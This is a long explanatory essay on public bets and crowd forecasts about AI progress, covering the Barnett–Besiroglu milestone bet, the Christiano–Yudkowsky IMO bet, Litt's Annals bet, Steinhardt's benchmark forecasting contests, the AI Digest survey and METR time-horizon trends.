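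AI has since become far more useful to economists. Furman (2026), a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, repeated in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* that if he ran the council again, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI systems over 20 staff who had doctorates or were working toward them. He thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's 35 did under him. This is one person's judgment, and many of his old colleagues objected, but it concerns the work that economics exams are meant to prepare people for.

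### Seven milestones

Barnett had taken the cautious side of a bet nine months before he challenged Caplan. In April 2022, a LessWrong post put the chance above 30% that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. In response, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against it in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They bet that AI would reach no more than one of seven listed milestones, either by January 1, 2026 at 1:1 odds or by January 1, 2030 at 3:1 odds in their favor.

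| Milestone | Barnett's view in hindsight | Status on January 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every one of the 57 tasks in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects | Guessing gives 25%, and the trend pointed past 90% | Unclear: the best models averaged about 90%, but the terms require every task |
| A training run of over 10^30 operations, or one costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Compute was doubling every six months | No run reached 10^30; the cost is unclear |
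| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition-style school problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine | Met: OpenAI's o1 passed 90% in 2024 |
| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, with one answer each | Incorrect programs could pass its checks | Unclear: developers had largely moved to newer tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had been told | Met: two companies' systems reached gold level in July 2025 |
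| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably at near-human speed | Still probably right | No public demonstration satisfied the terms |
| Tesla's self-driving system making less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Ordinary drivers manage this, so the bar was low | Not shown: Tesla's figures came from supervised cars |

Two milestones were enough to lose the bet, and AI had reached both of the mathematical ones, so the unclear rows cannot change the result.

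Few people took the offer. Tomás B. accepted the 2026 version at $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger accepted the 2030 version, risking $1,500 to win $500, which made sense only if he thought the chance of two or more milestones was above 75%. One LessWrong moderator pointed out that the original post had given a probability of about 30% for dangerous AI. Someone who believed that could reasonably turn down both bets. Barnett replied that the seven tasks should look trivial to anyone who expected AGI soon, and so should seem much more likely than AGI itself.

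Other readers raised the usual objection that winnings from a bet on catastrophe are worth little if it happens. Another said that a 33% return over eight years was worse than an index fund's. For these reasons, the small number of takers is weak evidence of whether the people warning of short timelines were sincere.

The terms also confused people about what Barnett believed. He said at the time that he had a more than 50% chance of losing the 2030 bet. He took it because he was risking $500 to win $1,500, so he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

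### Why Barnett thought it was a bad bet

Barnett lost confidence within months. After a Google model did far better on MATH than earlier systems in mid-2022, he downloaded and read the problems. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a set of difficult competition problems, but he found that an ordinary algebra program could solve many of them. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, which was already three years old. He cut his estimate of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%.

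In a later retrospective, he reviewed all seven milestones and judged that he had predicted poorly on almost every one. On MMLU and compute, he had not extended the existing trend. A comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave his conclusion that past trends implied a loss "unless progress slows down by a lot". One reader thought he was too hard on himself about MMLU, since average people score about 35% on it and GPT-3 had scored only about 45%.

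Putting seven milestones into one bet made these errors worse. If each had a 25% chance and they were independent, the chance of reaching no more than one would be only 44%, which would put Barnett and Besiroglu at a disadvantage at even odds. If the milestones always came together or not at all, the chance would be 75%. The actual chance was somewhere in between, because the same improvements in language models raised several of the scores at once. Someone offering a bet like this has to estimate how closely the milestones are linked as well as how likely each one is.

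### Conceding early

Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although he did not think he had lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, which did not show that it had passed 80% on each of the 57 tasks. But he thought any win would now probably be on a technicality, and he preferred to pay. Besiroglu conceded on December 23, 2023, two years before the deadline. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if the world turned out "unexpectedly in our favor".

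Barnett disagreed with readers who took the concession as proof that the original post had been right about short timelines. His median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He expected regulation, war and other obstacles to delay the economic effects until long after models had passed the tests.

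Early concessions make it harder to compare the two camps' records. As with the image bet, only the person betting on AI can win before the deadline, so counting finished bets before then overstates the trend extrapolators' success. Concessions add to this imbalance because they also come early. They depend on temperament too. Barnett paid when he thought he would very probably lose, while Caplan, who thought the same about his own bet that month, did not pay.

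### Test scores and the physical world

Barnett still defended only the prediction about the dishwashing robot. When he made the offer, he wrote that he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI were close while robots still couldn't wash dishes and cars still couldn't drive themselves well. The person who wrote the original post replied that dangerous AI might need only excellent software engineering, while driving and handling objects need an accurate model of the physical world. The results so far fit that reply better, since AI passed the mathematical milestones before the deadline but neither of the physical ones.

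Part of the difference comes from how the terms were written. A model could get one MMLU question in five wrong and still pass. The robot could not use preprogrammed movements, had to make errors in less than 1% of its runs, and could take no more than 120% of a person's average time. The car was allowed one major mistake in 100,000 miles. A language model held to a 1% error rate in 2025 would have passed far fewer tests.

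The physical milestones also depended on what companies chose to publish. Tesla would have had to report the mistakes its cars would have made without human intervention, which companies have little reason to publish. Results on the older benchmarks could also stop appearing. Barnett said on Manifold that he might still win if people stopped publishing results on the tests in the bet, and developers did largely drop APPS. The bettors could have reduced this risk by agreeing to run the tests themselves on the closing date, as Caplan and Barnett did with the midterms.

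## Bets on mathematics

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had made an earlier bet on the Olympiad gold medal that counted against Barnett in 2025. Both work on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI pursue what people intend. They expected AI to become powerful enough to remake the world but disagreed about how abruptly that would happen. Christiano expected AI to speed up the economy visibly for some years beforehand, while Yudkowsky thought the decisive change could come with little warning.

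### Eight percent against sixteen

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives high-school students six problems over two days. Solving five, or in some years four, earns a gold medal. In November 2021 Yudkowsky put at least 16% on AI being able to win gold by the end of 2025. Christiano first guessed that this was out of reach, but after looking up old problems and medal cutoffs he settled on 8%. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano 2022) gives both numbers, and Christiano later fixed Yudkowsky's at exactly 16%. They staked their reputations but no money.

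Yudkowsky and Christiano had struggled to find anything to bet on. Yudkowsky named events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before any catastrophe. Christiano looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely. They found no clear disagreement of that kind that would "resolve before the end of days", and settled for a question about a field Christiano had never worked in.

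Christiano wrote that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit". This is the difference between their log scores, with logarithms taken to base 2:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = log₂ 2 = 1

If an AI won gold, an observer who had trusted the two men equally would favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits, so he would need nearly eight such results to offset one loss. A reader thought even 2 to 1 was far too much for a question neither man had studied, and suggested something like 1.05 to 1. Christiano agreed that not updating much would be reasonable.

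Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but both men thought a gold medal unlikely. After an AI achieved one, their Brier scores were 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%. Most forecasters in 2021 were even more doubtful. In July of that year, the median predicted date for an AI gold medal was 2043.

Christiano put only 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. He thought this a better test of what he doubted than a gold medal, which a program might win in a lucky year by solving enough problems that are hard for people but need only routine calculation. He defined the hardest problem as number 6, or as number 3 if number 6 was about geometry, or if number 3 was about combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and number 6 about algebra. Yudkowsky never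 gave a probability for this event.

Christiano also said a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he said people would learn little from the result about extrapolating trends, because AI theorem-proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. Yudkowsky's win is therefore poor evidence for the trend extrapolators' method.

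### Gold in July 2025

Shortly before the 2025 contest, traders in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance at 45%, down from about 85% earlier. Some traders thought a new model could also qualify by solving the 2024 problems, provided it had never seen them, because Yudkowsky had spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano replied on Manifold that only the 2025 Olympiad counted.

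Christiano then posted his terms for conceding. An AI built before July 15, 2025 had to solve enough problems for a gold medal, with no partial credit. It had 4.5 hours for each day's three problems and could submit one proof per problem. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best, but he would accept its own grading of the proofs if that looked defensible.

OpenAI and Google each announced a system that had solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), both scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. The IMO's president confirmed Google's score. OpenAI had not entered officially and had three former medalists grade its proofs. Christiano accepted that an AI had won gold, and the market closed as "yes" on December 9.

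A rule of the IMO Grand Challenge, the contest the two men had in mind in 2021, could have reversed the outcome. It required developers to release the AI publicly before the Olympiad, and neither company had released its winning system. Yudkowsky had set the rule aside as a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and Christiano's final terms left it out.

Problem 6 was a combinatorics problem, so it counted as the hardest problem under Christiano's definition, and his more confident prediction held. He gained no credit over Yudkowsky for it, because Yudkowsky had not given a probability to compare with Christiano's 4%.

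Before the contest, Christiano said he thought 8% was too low because people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own domain and because Yudkowsky had picked the prediction he disagreed with most. Christiano added that progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

### How much the medal showed

The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that a team leader could turn a weak team into gold medalists by changing the format, such as by giving the students several days per question, submitting only the best of six answers, or withdrawing quietly after a failure. He declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance. Christiano's terms covered time and repeated attempts but did not limit computing power or the number of companies that could try.

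Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes a different objection, that the problems were a poor test. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team:

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | Performance of the two systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved, with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved the way people do |
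| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved the way people do |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved the way people do |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No correct answer |

AI could already solve problems as hard as the contest's first five. In May, Google had announced that its Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. In 2024, its specialized system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40, though with more time than contestants get. Problem 6 was rated 50, and only three problems had been that hard since 2000, including this one. Because no problem in the contest was rated between 25 and 50, the results could only place AI's limit somewhere in that range.

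Before the contest, Greg Burnham had written in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that AlphaProof had a 70% chance of gold, almost entirely because there might be few hard combinatorics problems. He said such a medal would make headlines but reveal little. Christiano had also worried about a lucky year of this kind. They were partly right, since the problems were unusually easy. But general language models won the medals by writing ordinary proofs, which Burnham had not expected so soon.

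The ratings also measure difficulty for people. Problem 1 had the lowest rating, but no publicly available model solved it in outside evaluators' tests. A person can see that removing one line leaves a smaller version of the same triangle, while the winning systems needed paragraphs of algebra to prove it. Epoch AI credited those systems with an advance in reliability because they submitted one proof per problem and made no logical errors in five of the proofs.

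In *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* (2025), a forum user started from OpenAI's o3 model, which succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people 20 minutes. The user assumed that this task length doubled every three months and allowed for nine months of progress, including six for the gap between a lab's internal and public models. That gives 160 minutes, above the 90 minutes that contestants have for each problem. A reader suspected that the user had adjusted the assumptions to fit the result. The forecast depends on the doubling time, since four months gives an estimate of 95 minutes and METR's original seven months gives only 49.

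After GPT-4's release, a LessWrong user bet $500 with Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute Yudkowsky founded, that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2026. Only the latest Olympiad counted, so that no model could have trained on its problems, and closed-source systems were allowed. The July results met these terms. The user thought that existing models had good intuitions but searched badly for solutions, and Google's system did explore several solutions at once before answering. The user also thought that people would have no fundamental advantage left once AI beat them at mathematics. Commenters replied that research problems can be arbitrarily long and hard, and one estimated that the hardest take 100 to 1,000 times as long as an Olympiad problem.

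### A paper worthy of the *Annals*

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made the same distinction in remarks that Willison (2025) reposted in July. He called the medal impressive but noted that research takes months or years. He asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not."

Litt had already made a related bet with Besiroglu in March 2025. Litt bet that AI could not produce a paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, by 2030. Besiroglu, who had taken the cautious side of the seven-milestone bet in 2022, bet that it could. Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt $750, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. At those odds, Besiroglu would gain on average if the chance of such a paper was above 25%, and Litt if it was lower. Litt said at the time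 that AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by 2030, but was unlikely to produce one alone.

The bettors settled the terms on social media, and later descriptions of them differ. Besiroglu (2025) set them out in detail for a Manifold market in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. Litt restated them in February 2026, in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, and again in an August interview.

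| Term | Besiroglu, March 2025 | Litt, February 2026 | Litt, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Number theory | Not specified | Number theory |
| Standard | 2025 *Annals* papers | "the best few papers published in 2025" | 2025 *Annals* papers |
| Human help | No detailed mathematical guidance | None | None |
| Cost per paper | Up to $100,000 of computing | Comparable to human experts | Not mentioned |
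| Deadline | March 2030 | By 2030 | By 2030 |
| Judge | Litt | Litt | Litt |

The February wording sets a higher standard, since "the best few papers" of a year are better than a typical *Annals* paper. The cost terms are more similar than they seem. Litt explained on Manifold that $100,000 was a rough estimate of what it costs a top mathematician to write such a paper.

Litt clarified the terms in other comments there. AI had to be able to produce such papers repeatedly, because the bet was a proxy for whether the best models were better than top mathematicians at research. But he expected an autonomous AI proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis to count by itself. He did not know how to settle the bet if models wrote great papers in only some parts of number theory. Litt, who was judging the bet with $750 of his own at stake, said he would lean toward Besiroglu in unclear cases.

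One Manifold trader put the chance below 10%. The trader thought models could not write 25 pages of original argument without a mistake unless developers found a completely different approach, perhaps integrating them with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

### Litt concedes

In his February 2026 statement Litt wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet." He thought he had misjudged even the models that already existed, though he said this was clearer in the mood of his earlier comments than in their content.

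In May OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI said a general model, not specially trained for mathematics, had produced the disproof without human input, The Washington Post reported. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers said he would recommend the proof to the *Annals* without hesitation, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026). Litt was one of nine mathematicians who signed a paper checking the proof.

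On August 1 OpenAI announced ten more results. Three of them solved problems from the catalogue of Erdős problems, and another constructed a non-sofic group, an algebraic object that mathematicians had not known to exist. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the catalogue, called the results "big news" but rejected talk of AI replacing mathematicians, because the system had drawn on more than a century of theory.

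Litt conceded within days, less than 18 months into a five-year bet. He told Be Giant that AI had not yet met the terms but would do so "very soon". The bet is therefore settled on his forecast, without a paper that met the terms. Conceding cost Litt money, so it is credible evidence of what he believed.

He had expected models to work more like people, so that a model that could write one *Annals* paper could write them all. Instead, they did excellent work in "a fairly small sliver" of mathematics. They still lacked many human skills, but they knew so much that they could often do without them. He had hoped his terms would not have to cover such an uneven result.

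### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, stated in 1859, is the claim that all the nontrivial points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. It has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof also covers a generalized form of the hypothesis and runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. The doubtful Manifold trader had correctly named the tool. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean community verified the proof.

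The proof belongs to number theory and far exceeds the standard of a typical *Annals* paper. Whether it meets the autonomy term is less clear, because the title of Mowshowitz's post credits Claude and Alpöge jointly. The May disproof more clearly meets that term, since OpenAI says nobody helped the model, but its subject is in doubt because it used number theory to answer a question about geometry. A strict judge could have disputed either result, but Litt's promise to lean toward Besiroglu would probably have settled the matter. In September, before the Riemann proof, Litt (2026) wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions".

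A ban on detailed guidance also doesn't cover what a model learned in training. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge for a year on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. He had put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex tool. OpenAI researchers then told him that an internal model had proved a major result about the equations. According to the LessWrong user anaguma in *anaguma's Shortform* (begun in 2024), Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. The terms of the Litt bet don't specify whether a proof built on such drafts would count as autonomous.

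The date surprised people on both sides. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone at dinner the night before asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he advised against being sure of such things anymore. Yudkowsky remarked that a week earlier, forecasters had still expected it in 2035.

Yudkowsky also argued that this proof answers the objection that AI systems' earlier successes might have been on famous problems that happened to be easy for them. People had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the result to watch for, whereas OpenAI could choose which of its results to announce after seeing which attempts had worked. This is a good point, and it also applies to Litt's bet, since he had named the hypothesis as a test in 2025.

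In his February statement, Litt asked whether a language model could invent something like the scheme, a concept that reorganized the study of geometry through algebra in the twentieth century. A bet on this would be harder to settle, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a new definition is valuable. Mathematicians may need decades to decide that, and the bettors would have to agree on which mathematicians to ask.

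## Crowd forecasts and trend lines for benchmark scores

A bet such as Litt's ends in a single payment, whereas a benchmark score changes every few months. Forecasters can therefore predict the score for several dates in a row, state their uncertainty each time, and adjust after a miss. Anyone can then check whether their errors are shrinking.

### How a crowd forecasts a number

To predict the best score on a benchmark next June, for example, each forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible scores. The forecaster's median is the score with half the probability below it, and an interval around the median, often one holding 80% or 90% of the probability, shows how unsure the forecaster is. The organizers then combine the answers, often by taking the median of the medians, which a few extreme guesses barely affect.

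Once the result is known, the organizers measure how far it fell from the median and where it fell in the distribution. If it fell at a forecaster's 41st percentile, the forecaster had given a 41% chance to a lower score. Over many questions, about one result in ten should fall outside a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals.

Building a forecasting record takes years. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on 111 questions about AI from Metaculus in 2019, and only 69 had clear answers by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

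### Steinhardt's contest

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose research group had released the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to how accurate their probabilities are, predicted the scores for June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025.

The best program at the time solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters' median predictions were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt had expected slower progress. He wrote that a system solving more than half of the problems would impress him, and that his own range might not have reached 50%.

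| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition-style school mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice academic exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognizing images that someone has altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. If the four questions were independent, calibrated forecasters would miss two or more only about 5% of the time. But the questions were not independent, so the two misses are closer to one piece of evidence against the forecasters' calibration than to two. Progress fell short of the forecast only on the adversarial images. Steinhardt found this worrying because that benchmark measures robustness, while the others measure capability.

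The MATH score came from Minerva, a model that Google announced on the day the forecasts fell due. One day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. An error measured on a single date therefore depends partly on luck. Luck does not explain the error in the forecasts for later years, though, because Minerva had already nearly reached the score that the crowd expected in 2025.

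Steinhardt looked for reasons to discount the miss. The prize money came to only about $20 per person for each question, Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be, and its forecasters usually worked on geopolitics. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, whose software had no such limit. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. The limit on width may have mattered more for MMLU. Eli Lifland, who took part, gave a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result if the software had allowed a wider distribution.

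The paper that introduced MATH reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, so substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale, according to a passage quoted by Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI forecasting. Minerva had both. Its developers trained it on more mathematical text and had it write out its reasoning. They also had it answer each question many times and took the most common answer, which added almost 17 points. A version with nearly nine times as many parameters scored only 7 points higher than a smaller one. The paper was right about what progress required, but that progress did not take years, as forecasters had expected. Extending the curve of accuracy against model size would also have led to a forecast that was too slow.

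One reader suggested that a better guide was how fast scores had risen on other benchmarks soon after researchers introduced them. On a language test called Lambada, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

### The second year

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts in a one-hour exercise with his research group, which he described in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). The best MATH score had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, and twelve more months at that rate would have brought it to 85.1%. He distrusted this extrapolation because scores on other benchmarks had often jumped and then slowed down. Assuming 60% of the earlier pace gave 71%, as did an estimate based on improvements that researchers could easily make. He then raised his forecast to 73% because the Metaculus median was 74%.

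| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, made in 2021 | 21% | – |
| Hypermind, as of July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | Close to Steinhardt's |
| Recent pace with no slowdown | 85.1% | 89% |
| **Result** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** |

Plain extrapolation was the worst of the 2022 forecasts for MATH and the best for MMLU. The MATH extrapolation started from one enormous jump, while the MMLU one started from several results over two years and included the gain from combining the strengths of two existing models, which nobody had yet done. Steinhardt had pointed out that this combination alone would score 74.2%, higher than Hypermind's median forecast for a year later.

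In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked himself and the Metaculus crowd about equal at the top, the experts and superforecasters from a separate tournament next, and Hypermind last. The actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Two results are too few to establish calibration, so he also checked the reasoning he had published with his forecasts. He had forgotten that developers train bigger models on more data, which improves them further, and had overlooked that a new record-holder can be worse than the old one in some respects. For example, the version of GPT-4 that set the 2023 record on MATH had trained on far less mathematical text than Minerva, the earlier record-holder.

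The wording of the question also affected whose forecasts looked right. The paper that reported the 69.6% score also described a better way of choosing among a model's answers, which added about 10 points but used training data that the rules did not allow. If the rules had allowed it, the result would have been near 80%, and Steinhardt's and Metaculus's medians would have been too low instead of too high. That August, another paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 when it could run code. Readers argued over whether this counted, because a comment on an earlier Metaculus question had ruled out calculators and the newer question had not. Steinhardt called it "a bit sketchy" that he was both a forecaster and the judge of unclear cases for MATH.

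One participant wrote afterwards that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Forecasting the best published score partly means predicting what companies have already built but not yet announced.

### Forecasts that look perfect at the end

Metaculus forecasts appear to have been very accurate on these benchmarks. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus forecasters for the best score by January 1, 2025. The final median of about 75 forecasters was 95%, the middle half of the forecast ran from 92.9% to about 97.2%, and the result was 94.8%. For MMLU in June 2023, the last median on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6%, and the result was 86.4%.

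Those final figures mostly reflect news, so they show little about how well anyone predicted the result. GPT-4's MMLU score had been public since March 2023, and forecasters on Barnett's question could revise until the day it closed. Forecasts made several years ahead are more informative. For the MATH score in June 2025, Hypermind's median forecast was 52% in 2021 and Metaculus's was 88% in July 2022. The best score had already reached 94.8% six months before June 2025, so the errors were at least 42.8 and 6.8 points.

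Part of this improvement comes from the scale, because scores cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far a high forecast can fall short. The Metaculus forecast of 88% implied that the best model would fail 12 problems in 100, more than twice the actual number of about 5. Both forecasts were too low, but the crowd corrected most of its error in a single year, after seeing Minerva.

### The survey of forecasts for 2025

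By the end of 2024, AI models were scoring close to the maximum on MATH and MMLU, and forecasters turned to harder tests. The publisher AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI analyzed the results. Most of the forecasters found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something like human extinction. The survey therefore mainly tested people who already expected fast progress.

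| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
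| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the starting scores on three of these benchmarks, and the organizers later updated the reference figures. On FrontierMath the best score went from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was around 30% below the final result, and the median from those who answered afterwards was around 10% above it. The near-perfect 40% came from pooling the two groups. Combining forecasts helps because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but this depends on having both kinds of forecaster. A much smaller crowd of 15 forecasters did worse on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). Their median was 65.7%, and even their 25th percentile, 52%, was above the result.

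The largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found two likely causes. Some respondents had noted that the tasks were hard but had not extended the benchmark's existing trend. Many others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that does well on hacking tasks attracts scrutiny, but the companies reported them. Those forecasters could have been right about the models' abilities and still predicted too low a score.

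On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters instead guessed too high. They argued that companies were tuning their models to this benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly to the top once they pass the middle. Both arguments were reasonable, and Epoch AI was puzzled that the score had stopped at 81%. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, had also guessed too high. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the scenario's publisher, AI Futures Project, reports that the scenario forecast 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

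Across all five benchmarks combined, 81% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the result, which is almost exactly what calibration requires. But only about two in five respondents gave usable intervals, and they all answered the same five questions, so a surprising result on one benchmark could have changed the figure a great deal.

The survey's forecasts were much less accurate outside the benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure, but many also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew almost fivefold from the correct starting point. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's main problem when about 0.6% did. They also gave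 probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' dangers. Three of those questions had a clear answer, which was "yes" each time, and the median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%. The average Brier score of these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

People who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly better than people who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Accurate predictions of next year's scores are therefore weak evidence for either view of when such machines will arrive.

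### The 2026 round

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest repeated the exercise for 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited forecasts until January 25 on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up human work. Final scores will not be available until the year is over.

On Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, traders put a 99% chance on the best score for FrontierMath's first three difficulty tiers reaching at least 80%, about twice the best score at the end of 2025. They put a 96% chance on METR reporting a time horizon above 20 hours.

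*Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check of one forecaster's predictions, reports that several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, after the best systems had failed the hardest problem in 2025. But no system had passed another of the forecaster's tests, an open-ended task that required turning a one-paragraph request into an original text game with ten hours of play as good as that of an admired existing game.

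### One hour, doubling every seven months

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has no ceiling at 100%, so forecasters can extend its trend line further than a benchmark score's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task.

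If the horizon is H₀ at the start and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

In March 2025 the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour, and METR had measured a doubling time of seven months. At that rate, the horizon would have been 2^(20/7), or about 7.2 hours, twenty months later in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours that month, almost four times as long. Reaching 27 hours by then required the horizon to double every 4.2 months.

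Someone who had chosen a different stretch of the same curve could have done much better, or much worse. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) published several doubling times in January, for its original 170 tasks and for an enlarged set of 228. Starting each from one hour in March 2025 gives these projections:

| Period and task set | Doubling time | Projected horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to March 2025, original tasks | 7 months | 7 hours |
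| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 13 hours |
| Since 2023, enlarged set | 131 days | 25 hours |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 48 hours |
| Since 2024, enlarged set | 89 days | 116 hours |

The 131-day line comes very close to 27 hours, but this is partly hindsight, because METR fitted the line to models released through late 2025. Forecasts made by extending the trend differed by a factor of 16, depending on when the forecaster decided the relevant trend began.

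Forecasters who expected a speed-up also misjudged its timing. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly compelling, and said such progress might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. He estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. In early 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of the group's forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5.

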